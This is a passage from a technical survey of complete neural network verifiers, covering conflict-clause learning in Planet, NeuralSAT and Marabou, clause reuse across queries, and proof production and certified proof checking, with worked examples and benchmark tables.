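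This rule can choose a different neuron from a rule based on width. Suppose neuron A has bounds of −2 and 18, neuron B has bounds of −4 and 4, and both affect the output equally. A rule based on width would split on A, whose range is more than twice as wide. But if the minimising input gives z = 8 for A and z = 0 for B, A's upper line is only 1 above the exact value and B's is 2 above it, so this rule splits on B. Finding the input takes almost no extra time, because the signs of the coefficients in the linear bound determine it. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this rule gave smaller search trees and shorter running times than established rules.

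Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, apply the approach to control systems, in which a network repeatedly reads a machine's state and steers it. They join copies of the controller and linear bounds on the machine's dynamics into one graph, with one copy for each time step. Their verifier, CLIPPER, can split a neuron in a controller or divide the range of a state variable to get tighter bounds on the dynamics. Because backward substitution runs through the whole graph, it preserves dependencies between time steps that a separate analysis of each step would lose.

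## Planet, NeuralSAT and reused conflicts: learning from failed phase combinations

When ordinary branch and bound discards a subproblem, it keeps no record of which phases caused the contradiction. If the same combination of phases occurs in another branch, the verifier has to find the contradiction again. SAT solvers avoid this by turning each failure into a new constraint, called a conflict clause. Planet and NeuralSAT apply the method to neuron phases, and a 2026 extension of Marabou carries conflict clauses over from one query to the next.

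### Phases as true-or-false variables

A small network with two inputs between −5 and 5 shows the method:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, z₃ = −x₁ − x₂ − 1,
y = a₁ + 2a₂ + 2a₃.

The forbidden outputs are y ≥ 21, and all three neurons are unstable. Each neuron gets a variable r, which is true if the neuron is active and false if it is inactive.

The SAT solver begins by guessing the value of one variable, which is called a decision. Each decision opens a new level. After every step, a numerical method checks whether the phases fixed so far still allow a forbidden output. Here the method uses backward substitution, deductions from single constraints, and a linear program that tests whether the fixed phases are compatible.

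| Step | Level | Fixed phases | Numerical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | none | y ≤ 34 |
| Decide r₁ | 1 | 1 active | y ≤ 29 |
| Decide r₂ | 2 | 1 and 2 active | y ≤ 29 |
| Decide r₃ | 3 | 1, 2 and 3 active | no solution |
| Backjump | 1 | 1 active, 3 inactive | y ≤ 20 |
| Backjump | 0 | 1 inactive | 2 and 3 active, then y ≤ 18 |

The first three steps prove nothing, because their bounds are above 21. At the fourth step, the phases of neurons 1 and 3 require z₁ ≥ 0 and z₃ ≥ 0, which conflicts with z₁ + z₃ = −1. The conflict doesn't involve neuron 2, so the solver learns the clause "not r₁ or not r₃".

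The solver then backjumps to the second-highest level among the decisions in the clause, here level 1, and undoes everything above it. Since r₁ is still true, the clause forces r₃ to be false. The solver makes this assignment by unit propagation, without guessing.

With neuron 3 inactive, the bound is y ≤ 2x₁ + 10 ≤ 20. This is a second conflict, which gives the clause "not r₁ or r₃". Together, the two clauses imply that r₁ is false whatever the value of r₃, so the solver learns "not r₁" and returns to level 0.

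Now a₁ = 0, and a forbidden output requires 2a₂ + 2a₃ ≥ 21. Neither term can reach 21 alone, so both neurons must be active. Then y = 2z₂ + 2z₃ = −4x₂ − 2 ≤ 18, which is below the required 21. The solver has no decision left to undo, so the query is UNSAT.

For this order of splits, ordinary branch and bound would check seven subproblems, and the SAT solver checks six. The saving is small because only one irrelevant neuron comes between neurons 1 and 3. With ten such neurons, the same contradiction could recur in up to 1,024 branches.

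The solver saves this single check only because the clause is short. If it had learned that neurons 1, 2 and 3 can't all be active, it would have returned to level 2 and checked the same seven subproblems as branch and bound. In general, a clause about c of n unstable neurons rules out 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ of the 2ⁿ phase combinations, so each additional neuron in the clause halves that number.

### Planet: clauses from linear programs

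*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers) presents Planet, a verifier that combines the SAT solver MiniSat with linear programs over a relaxation of the whole network. Planet supports ReLUs and max-pooling neurons. A max-pooling neuron outputs the largest of its inputs, and its phase is defined by which input that is.

Before the search, Planet bounds every neuron with interval arithmetic and builds the triangle relaxations. It then tightens the bounds by solving two linear programs per neuron, and repeats this step until the bounds hardly change. These programs include the condition on the output, so Planet already used the idea behind forward-backward analysis in 2017.

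After each decision, Planet propagates intervals until it can fix no more phases, which takes far less time than solving a linear program. It then solves a linear program over the relaxation with all the fixed phases. If the program has no solution, Planet has found a conflict.

Planet uses elastic filtering to find out which phases caused the conflict. It gives each fixed phase a slack variable, which measures how far a solution violates that phase, and minimises the total slack. It then forces the largest slack to zero and solves the program again, repeating this until no solution exists. The phases whose slack it has forced to zero contradict each other, so only these phases go into the clause.

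In the example, with all three neurons fixed as active and equal weights on the slacks, the calculation goes as follows:

| Slack forced to zero | Slack of neuron 1 | Slack of neuron 2 | Slack of neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| neuron 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| neurons 1 and 3 | no solution | | |

The result is the short clause "not r₁ or not r₃". Planet pays for it with several linear programs instead of one.

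Planet also learns from linear programs that do have a solution. It finds the solution that minimizes the total output of the undecided ReLUs. In that solution, many neurons usually satisfy their exact activation functions. Planet records their phases as compatible and can skip the linear program if the SAT solver chooses those phases later. If the smallest total is above zero, at least one undecided ReLU must be active, which gives another clause.

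Bunel and colleagues point out that Planet has no rule of its own for ranking the neurons it could split. It relies on MiniSat's general rule for choosing variables, which isn't based on how much a split would improve the output bound.

### How much the clauses contributed in Planet

Ehlers tested Planet on a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The 500 queries came from a search for the largest safe change to each of 100 inputs. The SMT solver Yices and the mixed-integer solver Gurobi were too slow for practical use when given only the queries. Ehlers then gave both solvers the linear approximation that Planet computes before its search. Yices was still slower than Planet, but Gurobi was slightly faster in most cases.

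Gurobi didn't have Planet's conflict clauses, so the approximation of the whole network probably accounts for most of the gain on these queries. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Planet, which spent most of its time in GLPK, a less optimised linear programming solver.

A second experiment used a digit classifier with 48 max-pooling neurons, each with 16 inputs, and 18 ReLUs. That makes 16⁴⁸ × 2¹⁸ = 2²¹⁰ phase combinations. (The paper gives 2¹⁶² for the same product.)

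| Question | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Does any image score at least 20 points higher as a 2 than as any other digit? | yes | 4 min 25 s |
| At least 30 points higher? | yes | 32 min 35 s |
| At least 35 points higher? | none | over 4 h |
| At least 50 points higher? | no | 4 min 41 s |
| Can a certain 3 become a 4 if each pixel changes by at most 8%? | no | 1 min 47 s |
| By at most 12%? | none | over 4 h |
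| By any amount, if the changes to neighbouring pixels differ by at most 5%? | no | 9 min 2 s |

The robustness queries kept the pixels near the border fixed. Planet was slowest near the point where the answer changes, and it learned long conflict clauses during the 12% query. Elastic filtering removes phases that a contradiction doesn't need, but it can't shorten a clause if the contradiction depends on the phases of many neurons.

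### NeuralSAT: clause learning with bound propagation

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, replace most of Planet's linear programming with bound propagation. DPLL(T) is the standard design of SMT solvers, in which a SAT solver handles the true-or-false variables and a separate theory solver handles the numbers. In their verifier, NeuralSAT, the SAT part sends the theory solver a list of fixed phases. The theory solver then works in four steps:

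1. It solves a linear program with the fixed phases and leaves out the undecided ReLUs. If there is no solution, it reports a conflict.
2. It uses the same program to tighten the range of each input.
3. It propagates bounds from these ranges to the output. If they exclude every forbidden output, it reports a conflict.
4. It checks the hidden neurons' new bounds and returns every phase that they settle.

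In the example, the second step tightens the upper bound on z₃. The decisions on neurons 1 and 2 give z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≥ 0, so x₁ lies in [0, 5], which lowers the bound from 9 to 4. Neuron 3 remains unstable, but its relaxation becomes tighter.

The SAT part receives only conflicts and phases. NeuralSAT also uses the numerical bounds to choose its next decision, following the FSB rule from the section on α,β-CROWN. General SMT solvers often avoid checking every undecided variable for an implied value because it takes too long. In NeuralSAT this check took only about 4% of the running time on average, because bound propagation had already computed the necessary bounds.

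NeuralSAT uses an implication graph to store the reason for each phase that unit propagation derives. After a conflict, it follows the graph backwards and replaces derived phases with the ones that led to them, as the example did when it combined two clauses into "not r₁".

Planet's SAT solver chooses the phases and learns clauses. This doesn't fit Duong and colleagues' claim that Planet and Reluplex gave up the benefits of clause learning because they handled splits inside the theory solver. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) also describes both Planet and Reluplex as using conflict analysis to rule out combinations of splits. NeuralSAT's novelty is combining clause learning with modern bound propagation and restarts.

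### Restarts and the missing experiment

A restart undoes all decisions but keeps the learned clauses. It helps when the first few splits were poor, because the search can begin again in a different order without repeating known contradictions. NeuralSAT restarted after 300 subproblems or 50 seconds, at most three times per query.

In a test on 60 difficult queries about CIFAR-10 classifiers, each limited to 30 minutes, NeuralSAT solved 38 without restarts and 58 with them. The median number of decisions fell by 9% with restarts, even though each restart repeats part of the search.

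Both versions learned clauses, so the test doesn't show how much the clauses contributed. A new order of splits can help by itself. Duong and colleagues argue that restarts would do little without learned clauses, because they would amount to rerunning the verifier with a different random seed. They didn't test a version with restarts but no clause learning, which would have settled the question.

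NeuralSAT handled large image classifiers on which Marabou, which didn't learn clauses, reported errors. This is indirect evidence that learning clauses helps, since the two verifiers differ in many other ways. Marabou did better on the small ACAS Xu networks and digit classifiers.

The team also argues from clause length. In the largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the average clause involved 16 neurons and so ruled out 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ phase combinations, or one in 65,536 of the total. The search would never have reached most of these anyway, so the number is a poor measure of the time saved.

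DeepCDCL (2024) is another verifier built on conflict-driven clause learning. It learns and manages clauses asynchronously to reduce the time this adds to the search.

### Stabilising neurons during the search

In the example, the SAT solver had to guess the phase of neuron 3 because bound propagation left it unstable. A linear program could have shown right after the first decision that neuron 3 is inactive, since z₃ = −z₁ − 1 ≤ −1 whenever neuron 1 is active. Solving such a program for every neuron after every decision would take too long, but a verifier can solve it for a few neurons.

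Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, add this step to NeuralSAT and call the extended version VeriStable. It builds a mixed-integer program from the phases fixed so far and picks up to 64 undecided neurons whose lower or upper bound is closest to zero. For each neuron, it first tightens the bound nearer to zero, and tightens the other only if the phase is still undecided. RefineZono uses a solver in a similar way, but VeriStable repeats the calculation during the search, when the fixed phases have simplified the program.

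VeriStable also processes up to 4,000 subproblems at once. It keeps both halves of each split on its list, so it no longer has to backtrack. It now applies learned clauses through unit propagation. When it takes a subproblem from the list, it first checks the phases against all the clauses and discards the subproblem if there is a conflict.

The team tested the additions on 51 difficult queries about digit classifiers, with a limit of 900 seconds per query. The average times count each unsolved query as 900 seconds.

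| Version | Solved | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 |
| With stabilisation | 6 | 833 |
| With parallel search | 14 | 713 |
| With parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 |
| With parallel search and stabilisation | 38 | 431 |
| With all three | 48 | 330 |

Stabilisation and parallel search work much better together than separately. Stabilisation settles most of its neurons early in the search, which makes the tree narrower, so a batch of 4,000 subproblems covers more of it. Restarts added three solved queries without stabilisation and ten with it, again with clause learning in every version.

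On these queries VeriStable also did better than α,β-CROWN, which solved 40, and MN-BaB, which solved 20. However, the team had removed every query that either of those two could solve within 200 seconds, which made the test harder for them than for VeriStable. On five standard benchmarks, VeriStable solved 528 queries and α,β-CROWN solved 525.

The developers later published a paper on the tool, *NeuralSAT* (2025), and entered the tool in that year's verification competition. It came second to α,β-CROWN among seven verifiers (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The developers emphasise that they don't tune its settings for individual benchmarks.

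### Why conflicts remain valid in stricter queries

Many tasks need a series of similar queries about the same network. For instance, a program may search for the largest ε for which an image classification is robust by trying one value after another. A verifier normally starts each query from scratch. Elsaleh and colleagues extend Marabou to reuse conflict clauses from earlier queries.

When a query is made stricter by shrinking its input region or its set of forbidden outputs, all conflict clauses from the original query remain valid. Any counterexample to the stricter query is also a counterexample to the original query with the same phases, because its input lies in the original region and its output is in the original forbidden set. A combination of phases that an old clause excludes therefore can't produce a counterexample to the stricter query.

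In the three-neuron example, the clause "not r₁" still holds if the inputs are limited to [−2, 2] or if the forbidden outputs become y ≥ 25. It fails if they become y ≥ 19, because the input x₁ = 5, x₂ = −4.5 makes neuron 1 active and gives the forbidden output 19.5. The clause "not r₁ or not r₃" would hold in any query about this network, because it follows from the weights alone. Marabou doesn't distinguish such clauses from those that depend on the query, so it reuses clauses only when the new query is stricter.

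At each node of the search tree, Marabou proceeds in this order:

1. It propagates bounds. If they prove the node UNSAT, it records the decisions on the path to the node as a conflict clause.
2. If the node is still open, it passes all phases settled so far to the SAT solver CaDiCaL, which compares them with the clauses. If they conflict, Marabou discards the node.
3. If the clauses imply further phases, Marabou adds these as bounds on the neurons. It then chooses the next split.

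With this order, Marabou propagates bounds once even at nodes that an old clause rules out, which Davis and Wu's method avoids. The advantage is that CaDiCaL can also use the phases that the new bounds have settled, so more clauses can apply.

A clause that lists every decision on a path is useless in the rest of the same search, because every other branch puts at least one of the listed neurons in the opposite phase. The clause can save work in a later query, where Marabou may split neurons in a different order or fix the phases of some through tighter bounds.

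### Three tasks in Marabou

In the first task, Elsaleh and colleagues looked for the largest safe ε for each of 1,000 images, to a precision of 0.001. They used a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Each query reused clauses only from queries with a larger ε. With reuse, the average time per image fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35, and Marabou found the answer for 185 of the 1,000 images instead of 160.

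The second task came from a control system for spacecraft docking. A training procedure repeatedly uses a verifier to check whether a second network proves the controller safe. Marabou gives each query five seconds. If a query times out, Marabou halves the widest input range and gives each half more time. Each half is a stricter query, so it can reuse clauses from the attempt that timed out.

This task gave the largest speed-up, a factor of 1.92. The average time on 491 queries fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, and Marabou solved all of them, up from 489. The team left out another 189 queries that needed no split, but Marabou had solved each in under five seconds, so including them would hardly change the result.

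The third task was to explain how a network classifies traffic signs. This means finding a small set of pixels that determines the classification, however the other pixels change. Marabou starts with all pixels fixed and tries to free groups of them. If freeing a group could change the classification, or if the query times out, Marabou fixes some of the group again, which makes the next query stricter. If the group can be freed, the next query concerns different pixels and can't reuse the clauses.

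Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any clauses to reuse. For these, the average explanation shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels, or by 0.5%. Marabou found smaller explanations sooner with reuse, but this advantage appeared only after about 20 seconds. Before that, it was sometimes slightly behind because it spent time recording clauses.

The "up to 1.9×" in the abstract is the speed-up on the best of three tasks. The radius search, a more common use of a verifier, became about a third faster, and the explanation task barely sped up. Some of the gain may not come from reusing conflicts, because the new version can also keep the encoded network in memory between queries, while the baseline may have had to encode it again each time.

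### The problem of long clauses

Marabou recorded many more conflicts than it could use:

| Task | Conflicts recorded | Nodes discarded or phases implied |
|---|---|---|
| Largest safe ε | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Spacecraft docking | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Traffic signs | 92.1 | 2.3 |

These are averages per task. Discarding one node near the top of the tree can save a lot of time, which may explain how so few events produced the speed-ups. Still, most clauses had no effect. Elsaleh and colleagues say this is likely because the clauses record every decision on the path, including those that the contradiction doesn't need.

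When bound propagation finds a conflict, it doesn't identify which decisions were needed to produce it. In NeuralSAT's published algorithm, for example, the theory solver returns only "false". If a linear program has no solution, a solver can look for a set of contradictory constraints, but backward substitution gives a single bound that depends on all the fixed phases together. A decision can also affect the result indirectly, by tightening the bounds of a neuron in a later layer.

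A verifier can test each decision by leaving it out and calculating the bound again. Suppose that in the three-neuron example, neurons 1 and 2 are active and neuron 3 is inactive, which gives y ≤ 20:

| Phase left out | Bound on y | Is y ≥ 21 still excluded? |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 25 | no |
| Neuron 2 | 20 | yes |
| Neuron 3 | 29 | no |

The clause can therefore omit neuron 2. But this test needs an additional propagation for every decision, so a path of 30 decisions needs at least 30 additional propagations. The test is worthwhile only if the shorter clause later saves more work than the test takes.

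BICCOS, the method of Zhou and colleagues for deriving cuts from subproblems that α,β-CROWN has already proved, does this extra computation to drop splits that the proof doesn't need. Planet's elastic filtering uses linear programs for the same purpose. NeuralSAT's implication graph takes much less computation, but it can only replace phases derived by unit propagation or from bounds. It can't remove an irrelevant decision from a conflict that the theory solver reports. Davis and Wu shorten clauses with their graph of implications between phases.

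Elsaleh and colleagues leave finding shorter conflicts to future work. For now, Marabou only avoids storing a clause if it already has one that lists a subset of the same phases. A proof that a subproblem is UNSAT could supply the information needed to shorten a conflict, because it shows which bounds the contradiction uses and which splits produced those bounds.

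## Marabou's proof mode: checking a result that used both levels

Marabou can record such a proof while it searches. Its developers added this feature so that users could check UNSAT answers and later used it to shorten conflict clauses.

A SAT answer is easy to check, because anyone can run the counterexample through the network. An UNSAT answer means only that a long search found no counterexample, and the search can go wrong. Verifiers are complex programs that may contain bugs, and most use floating-point arithmetic, where rounding errors can build up. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2021 papers on exploiting such errors, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* and *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*. Leading verifiers have also given wrong answers in competitions.

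Comparing verifiers reveals a wrong UNSAT answer only if another verifier or an attack finds the counterexample. SoundnessBench, a set of test queries, therefore includes queries with planted counterexamples that are hard for attacks to find. A verifier that answers UNSAT on one of these queries must be wrong. These tests can expose a bug, but they can't confirm the answer to a new query.

For its result to be checked, the verifier must supply a certificate that a separate program, the proof checker, can examine. As *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains, the user then has to trust only the checker, which is much simpler than the verifier. The certificate may be very large. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) note that a way to produce polynomial-size certificates for all UNSAT queries would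 prove that NP = coNP. Whether the two are equal is a major open problem, and the answer may be no.

### Proving that linear constraints contradict each other

The constraints x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 2 and 2x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 5 have no common solution, because doubling the first gives 2x₁ + 4x₂ ≤ 4, and subtracting the second leaves 0 ≤ −1. The multipliers 2 and 1 are enough to repeat this argument. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. It takes a linear programming solver to find them, but anyone can then check them using only multiplication and addition.

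Marabou's linear constraints are equations, plus a lower and an upper bound for each variable. Its certificates need a list of multipliers, one per equation, called a proof vector. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the results and moves everything to the left, leaving zero on the right. It then calculates the largest value the left-hand side can take within the variables' bounds. If this value is negative, the constraints contradict each other.

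Simplex supplies the vector with almost no extra work. Each row it works with is already a combination of the original equations, so Marabou only has to record which combination.

### The proof tree

Isac, Barrett and colleagues give an example with x₁ in [2, 3], x₂ in [−1, 1] and

z₁ = x₁ − x₂, z₂ = −2a₁, y = a₂.

The forbidden outputs lie between 0.25 and 0.5. A proof with two case splits has three leaves:

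| Leaf | Bound from the query or split | Contradicting bound |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 inactive | z₁ ≤ 0 | z₁ = x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 |
| Neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | a₂ ≤ 0 | a₂ = y ≥ 0.25 |
| Both active | z₂ ≥ 0 | z₂ = −2x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ −2 |

The certificate has the same shape as the search tree. Each inner node records a split, and each leaf records a contradiction, normally as a proof vector. The checker confirms that every split covers both phases of a ReLU and that every leaf is contradictory.

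No combination of linear equations can produce a bound derived from a ReLU, so Marabou records such a bound as a lemma, which consists of a proof vector for the original bound and the name of the rule applied to it. The permitted rules are built into the checker. In the example, a single lemma makes both splits unnecessary. Since a₂ ≥ 0.25, neuron 2 is active and z₂ ≥ 0.25, which is impossible because z₂ = −2a₁ can't be positive.

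Bounds derived from equations need no lemma. For every variable, Marabou keeps one vector that explains its current lower bound and another that explains its upper bound. When Marabou tightens a bound, it combines the vectors of the bounds it used. Each vector therefore explains its bound directly in terms of bounds from the query, a split or a lemma, however many intermediate steps there were. With three variables and two equations per ReLU, the vectors for an ACAS Xu network together hold about a million numbers.

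### A certificate for a proof from both levels

The section on Marabou described a query that neither level could settle alone. Its inputs lie in [−1, 1], and

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 2, z₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 3, z₃ = x₁ − 0.25,
z₄ = 4a₁ − 4a₂, y₁ = a₁ + a₄, y₂ = a₃.

An output is forbidden if y₁ ≥ 3.5 and y₂ ≤ 0.2. Network-level propagation showed that neuron 4 is inactive, and constraint-level deduction then found the contradiction. One certificate records both deductions, with two lemmas and no splits. As before, t = a − z ≥ 0 for each neuron.

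| Step | Combination of equations | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma 1 | z₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 2 ≥ 0 | Neuron 1 is active, so t₁ ≤ 0 |
| Lemma 2 | z₄ = −4 + 4t₁ − 4t₂ ≤ −4 | Neuron 4 is inactive, so a₄ ≤ 0 |
| Leaf | y₁ = y₂ + x₂ + 2.25 + t₁ + a₄ − t₃ ≤ 3.45 | Contradicts y₁ ≥ 3.5 |

The second line is the network-level step. It combines five equations from two layers, but the checker checks it the same way as any other combination, whether Marabou found it by propagation or by pivoting.

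The certificate also doesn't use the fact that neuron 2 is active. Lemma 2 needs only t₂ ≥ 0, which always holds. Marabou would probably have recorded a lemma about neuron 2 anyway, because there is no way to tell in advance which bounds the final contradiction will need.

### Network-level steps that don't fit

The network-level step above has a short proof because neuron 1 is active, which makes its activation constraint linear. At an unstable neuron, backward substitution may need the upper line of the triangle relaxation. Marabou's lemmas only state bounds on single variables, so they can't express this line.

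A small example shows the effect. Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], with

z₁ = x₁, z₂ = −x₁, z₃ = x₂, z₄ = −x₂,

and let the forbidden outputs be a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ ≥ 2.5. The upper lines are a ≤ ½z + ½, and adding all four gives a sum of at most 2. This proves the property without a split. With only the bounds on single variables, each a can still be 1 at x₁ = x₂ = 0, which allows a sum of 4. Marabou then has to split on a neuron. If neuron 1 is active, neuron 2 is inactive, so a₃ and a₄ must both be at least 0.5, which is impossible. The other half is similar.

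A checker could accept a rule for the upper line, since the line follows from l ≤ z ≤ u in both phases. But the checker would also need proofs of l and u. Bound propagation computes these for every neuron in a layer, using the lines of all earlier layers, so each new pair of bounds needs its own derivation. One pass over a layer of 256 neurons produces 512 bounds, and Marabou normally repeats the pass at every search state. Many of these bounds will not be used to derive the final contradiction.

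In 2022, the developers switched off the bound-propagation methods that proof production did not support. Wu and colleagues report that in 2024, Marabou 2.0 could still produce proofs with only some of its features, and not when solving in parallel. Later versions added proofs for parallel solving and for networks with max-pooling and leaky ReLUs, although no single version described here combines all of these. Proof production still does not support symbolic propagation. The proof also does not cover the simplifications that Marabou makes before the search, so checking the proof does not show that those simplifications were correct.

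### The first results

Isac, Barrett and colleagues tested proof production on 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which Marabou found 113 to be UNSAT. Recording the proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average. This figure excludes any time that the disabled methods might have saved. Checking a proof took 66.5% less time than solving the query, on average.

Of the more than 1.46 million leaves in the certificates, only 77 failed the check. These failures affected 16 queries, and a large share came from one query. The team passed each failed leaf to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed all 77 as UNSAT in less than 20 seconds each. Marabou's answers were therefore correct even though the proofs were faulty.

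General SMT solvers are far too slow to verify whole networks of this size. But at the leaves, most phases are already fixed, so a fast verifier can do most of the verification and leave the numerically difficult parts to a slower, more exact solver.

### Removing lemmas that the proof doesn't need

Storing every lemma can take more memory than the search. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* shrinks the proofs by working backwards from each leaf. The leaf's proof vector shows which bounds the contradiction uses. If one of those bounds came from a lemma, the method keeps the lemma and examines its proof vector in the same way. Once Marabou has finished the part of the tree where a lemma applies, it can delete the lemma if this backward pass didn't reach it.

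The method can also drop a lemma that a contradiction uses but doesn't need. In the paper's example, the left-hand side of the combined equation is at most −2. Replacing a lemma's bound with the original, looser one raises this maximum to −1. That is still negative, so the leaf no longer needs the lemma. (The published pseudocode would also drop a lemma if this raised the maximum to exactly 0, which would no longer prove a contradiction.)

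The table compares Marabou's original proofs with those from the version that also accounts for how many other lemmas each lemma depends on. Proof size is the total number of proof vectors for lemmas and leaves.

| Benchmark | Proof size | Solving time, seconds | Checking time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 53,145 | 266 → 288 | 66.4 → 8.2 |
| CERSYVE, safety certificates for control systems | 163,592 → 51,493 | 87 → 105 | 13.8 → 2.8 |
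| CORA, digit classifier | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,278 → 1,406 | 1,633 → 365 |
| MaxLeaky, max-pooling and leaky ReLUs | 55,343 → 34,847 | 61 → 60 | 2.7 → 1.9 |
| SafeNLP, sentence classifiers | 55,067 → 10,063 | 14.7 → 15.9 | 5.9 → 1.0 |

These averages cover only queries that every version solved. The original proofs for the digit classifier took longer to check than to find, but after minimisation, checking took about a quarter of the solving time.

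Using less memory also let Marabou solve more queries. With 16 GB, the original version solved 123 of 180 ACAS Xu queries and ran out of memory on the other 57. Removing only the lemmas that no contradiction depended on raised the number solved to 151 and eliminated the memory failures. The two versions that removed further lemmas solved 148 and 140, so smaller proofs didn't always justify the additional analysis.

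### From a proof vector to a conflict clause

The same backward search can find the splits responsible for a contradiction. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) use it in *PICID*, a verifier that combines Marabou with the SAT solver CaDiCaL. When PICID reaches a contradiction, it looks up where each bound in the proof came from. It ignores bounds from the query, adds any decision it finds to the conflict clause, and follows lemmas back to their own sources.

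In the three-neuron example from the previous section, the proof vector adds the equations for z₁ and z₃, so the contradiction uses only the decisions on neurons 1 and 3. PICID therefore learns the short clause "not r₁ or not r₃". Planet's elastic filtering needed three linear programs to find this clause, whereas PICID extracts it from a proof it already has. Each clause PICID learns also has its own proof.

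The next table compares the number of UNSAT answers on four benchmarks with the number from a version of Marabou that writes proofs in the same format.

| Benchmark | Queries | Marabou with proofs | PICID | PICID on 16 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 82 | 95 | 110 |
| CERSYVE | 20 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| SafeNLP | 1,080 | 202 | 246 | 263 |
| Digit classifiers | 540 | 165 | 209 | 215 |

On the UNSAT queries that every method solved, PICID was 2.3 to 5 times as fast as Marabou without using parallel processing. For the digit classifiers, it found 25 counterexamples, while Marabou found 36. The experiments don't isolate the effect of the shorter clauses, because PICID also chooses its splits differently. A version that learned clauses from complete lists of decisions, as in the work of Elsaleh and colleagues, would have been a better comparison.

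### What the checker found

PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, so an independent checker called Carcara can examine them. Carcara uses exact arithmetic and has much less code than PICID. If Marabou detects that one of its proof vectors is wrong, PICID marks that step as a hole, and Carcara can still check the rest of the proof.

Without parallel processing, PICID produced 504 proofs on the four benchmarks, and 500 of them passed in full. Another 54 UNSAT answers had no proof because Marabou had settled those queries during its initial simplifications.

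Three of the four faulty proofs came from CERSYVE, where only five of eight proofs passed. Carcara rejected two of the three outright. The third had holes, and this time the answer was wrong too. PICID had returned UNSAT for a query on which Marabou found a counterexample. The check flagged this one wrong answer, and the holes narrowed down which parts of the search could have caused it. Numerical problems can be concentrated in a few networks, so a success rate of over 99% is a poor guide to results on a new benchmark.

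### Verifying the checker

A faulty checker could accept a faulty proof. Marabou's original checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, and no one has formally verified Carcara. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents a new checker, Imarabou, written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover and exact arithmetic. An earlier paper, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), proposed several checking modes that trade some reliability for speed.

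Desmartin and colleagues used Imandra to verify the core of Imarabou, proving that if the checker accepts a proof vector, the linear constraints have no solution. This required a formal proof of one direction of the Farkas lemma. The other direction, that a vector exists for every contradiction, matters only for producing proofs. They also proved some properties of how the checker handles splits and lemmas, but they leave verification of the whole program to future work.

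The added reliability makes checking slower. According to the PICID paper, Imarabou also does not support basic optimisations that verifiers use, which limits it to small networks.

### Certificates for bound propagation

NeuralSAT, which relies heavily on bound propagation, can also produce proofs. They contain less detail than Marabou's, and the checker has to fill in the gaps by solving mixed-integer programs. It does so in floating-point arithmetic, so it can make the same kind of errors as the verifier.

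In the PICID experiments, NeuralSAT found 135 of the ACAS Xu queries to be UNSAT, compared with 95 for PICID without parallel processing. But only 58 of NeuralSAT's UNSAT answers had a proof that passed the check, compared with 94 for PICID. Of the other 77, the checker ran out of time or memory on 22, and NeuralSAT produced no proof for 55. Checking a proof took an average of 47 minutes for NeuralSAT and 8 for PICID. The team could generate NeuralSAT proofs only for this benchmark, so the comparison may not hold for larger networks, where bound propagation has a greater advantage.

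α,β-CROWN's multipliers suggest another kind of certificate. A verifier could save the α and β values that settled each subproblem, and a checker could use them to repeat the final backward pass in exact arithmetic. The checker would still need proven bounds for the unstable hidden neurons, which is the same difficulty that Marabou faces.

Verifying the method once would avoid a separate proof for each answer. The PICID paper describes *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) as an attempt to do this for bound-propagation methods written in a special-purpose language. The Rocq-NN-Roll prover (2026) is a complete program with a formal proof of correctness, but so far it can handle only networks with a few neurons.

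*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) divides the certificate into two parts. The first proves the property for a simpler, abstract version of the network, which existing proof-producing verifiers can do. The second proves that the result also holds for the original network. The framework is preliminary, but it would give a network-level simplification its own proof, separate from the search that follows.

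## What the verifiers exchange, and how they score on shared tests

The table compares ten verifiers from earlier sections by what they pass to the network-level analysis and what they get back from it. "Complete" means complete for ReLU networks.

| Verifier | To the network-level analysis | Back from it | When | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | has no such analysis | – | – | yes |
| Planet | fixed phases | implied phases, conflict clauses | after every decision | yes |
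| Marabou (2019) | bounds and phases | bounds and phases | when heuristics call for it | yes |
| Marabou 2.0 | bounds and phases | bounds and phases | at every new search state | yes |
| Marabou with partial multi-neuron relaxation | joint bounds on two or three neurons | bounds on single neurons | up to ten rounds before the search | yes |
| kPoly (ERAN) | intervals tightened with joint constraints | bounds on sums and differences of neurons | during a single pass through the layers | no |
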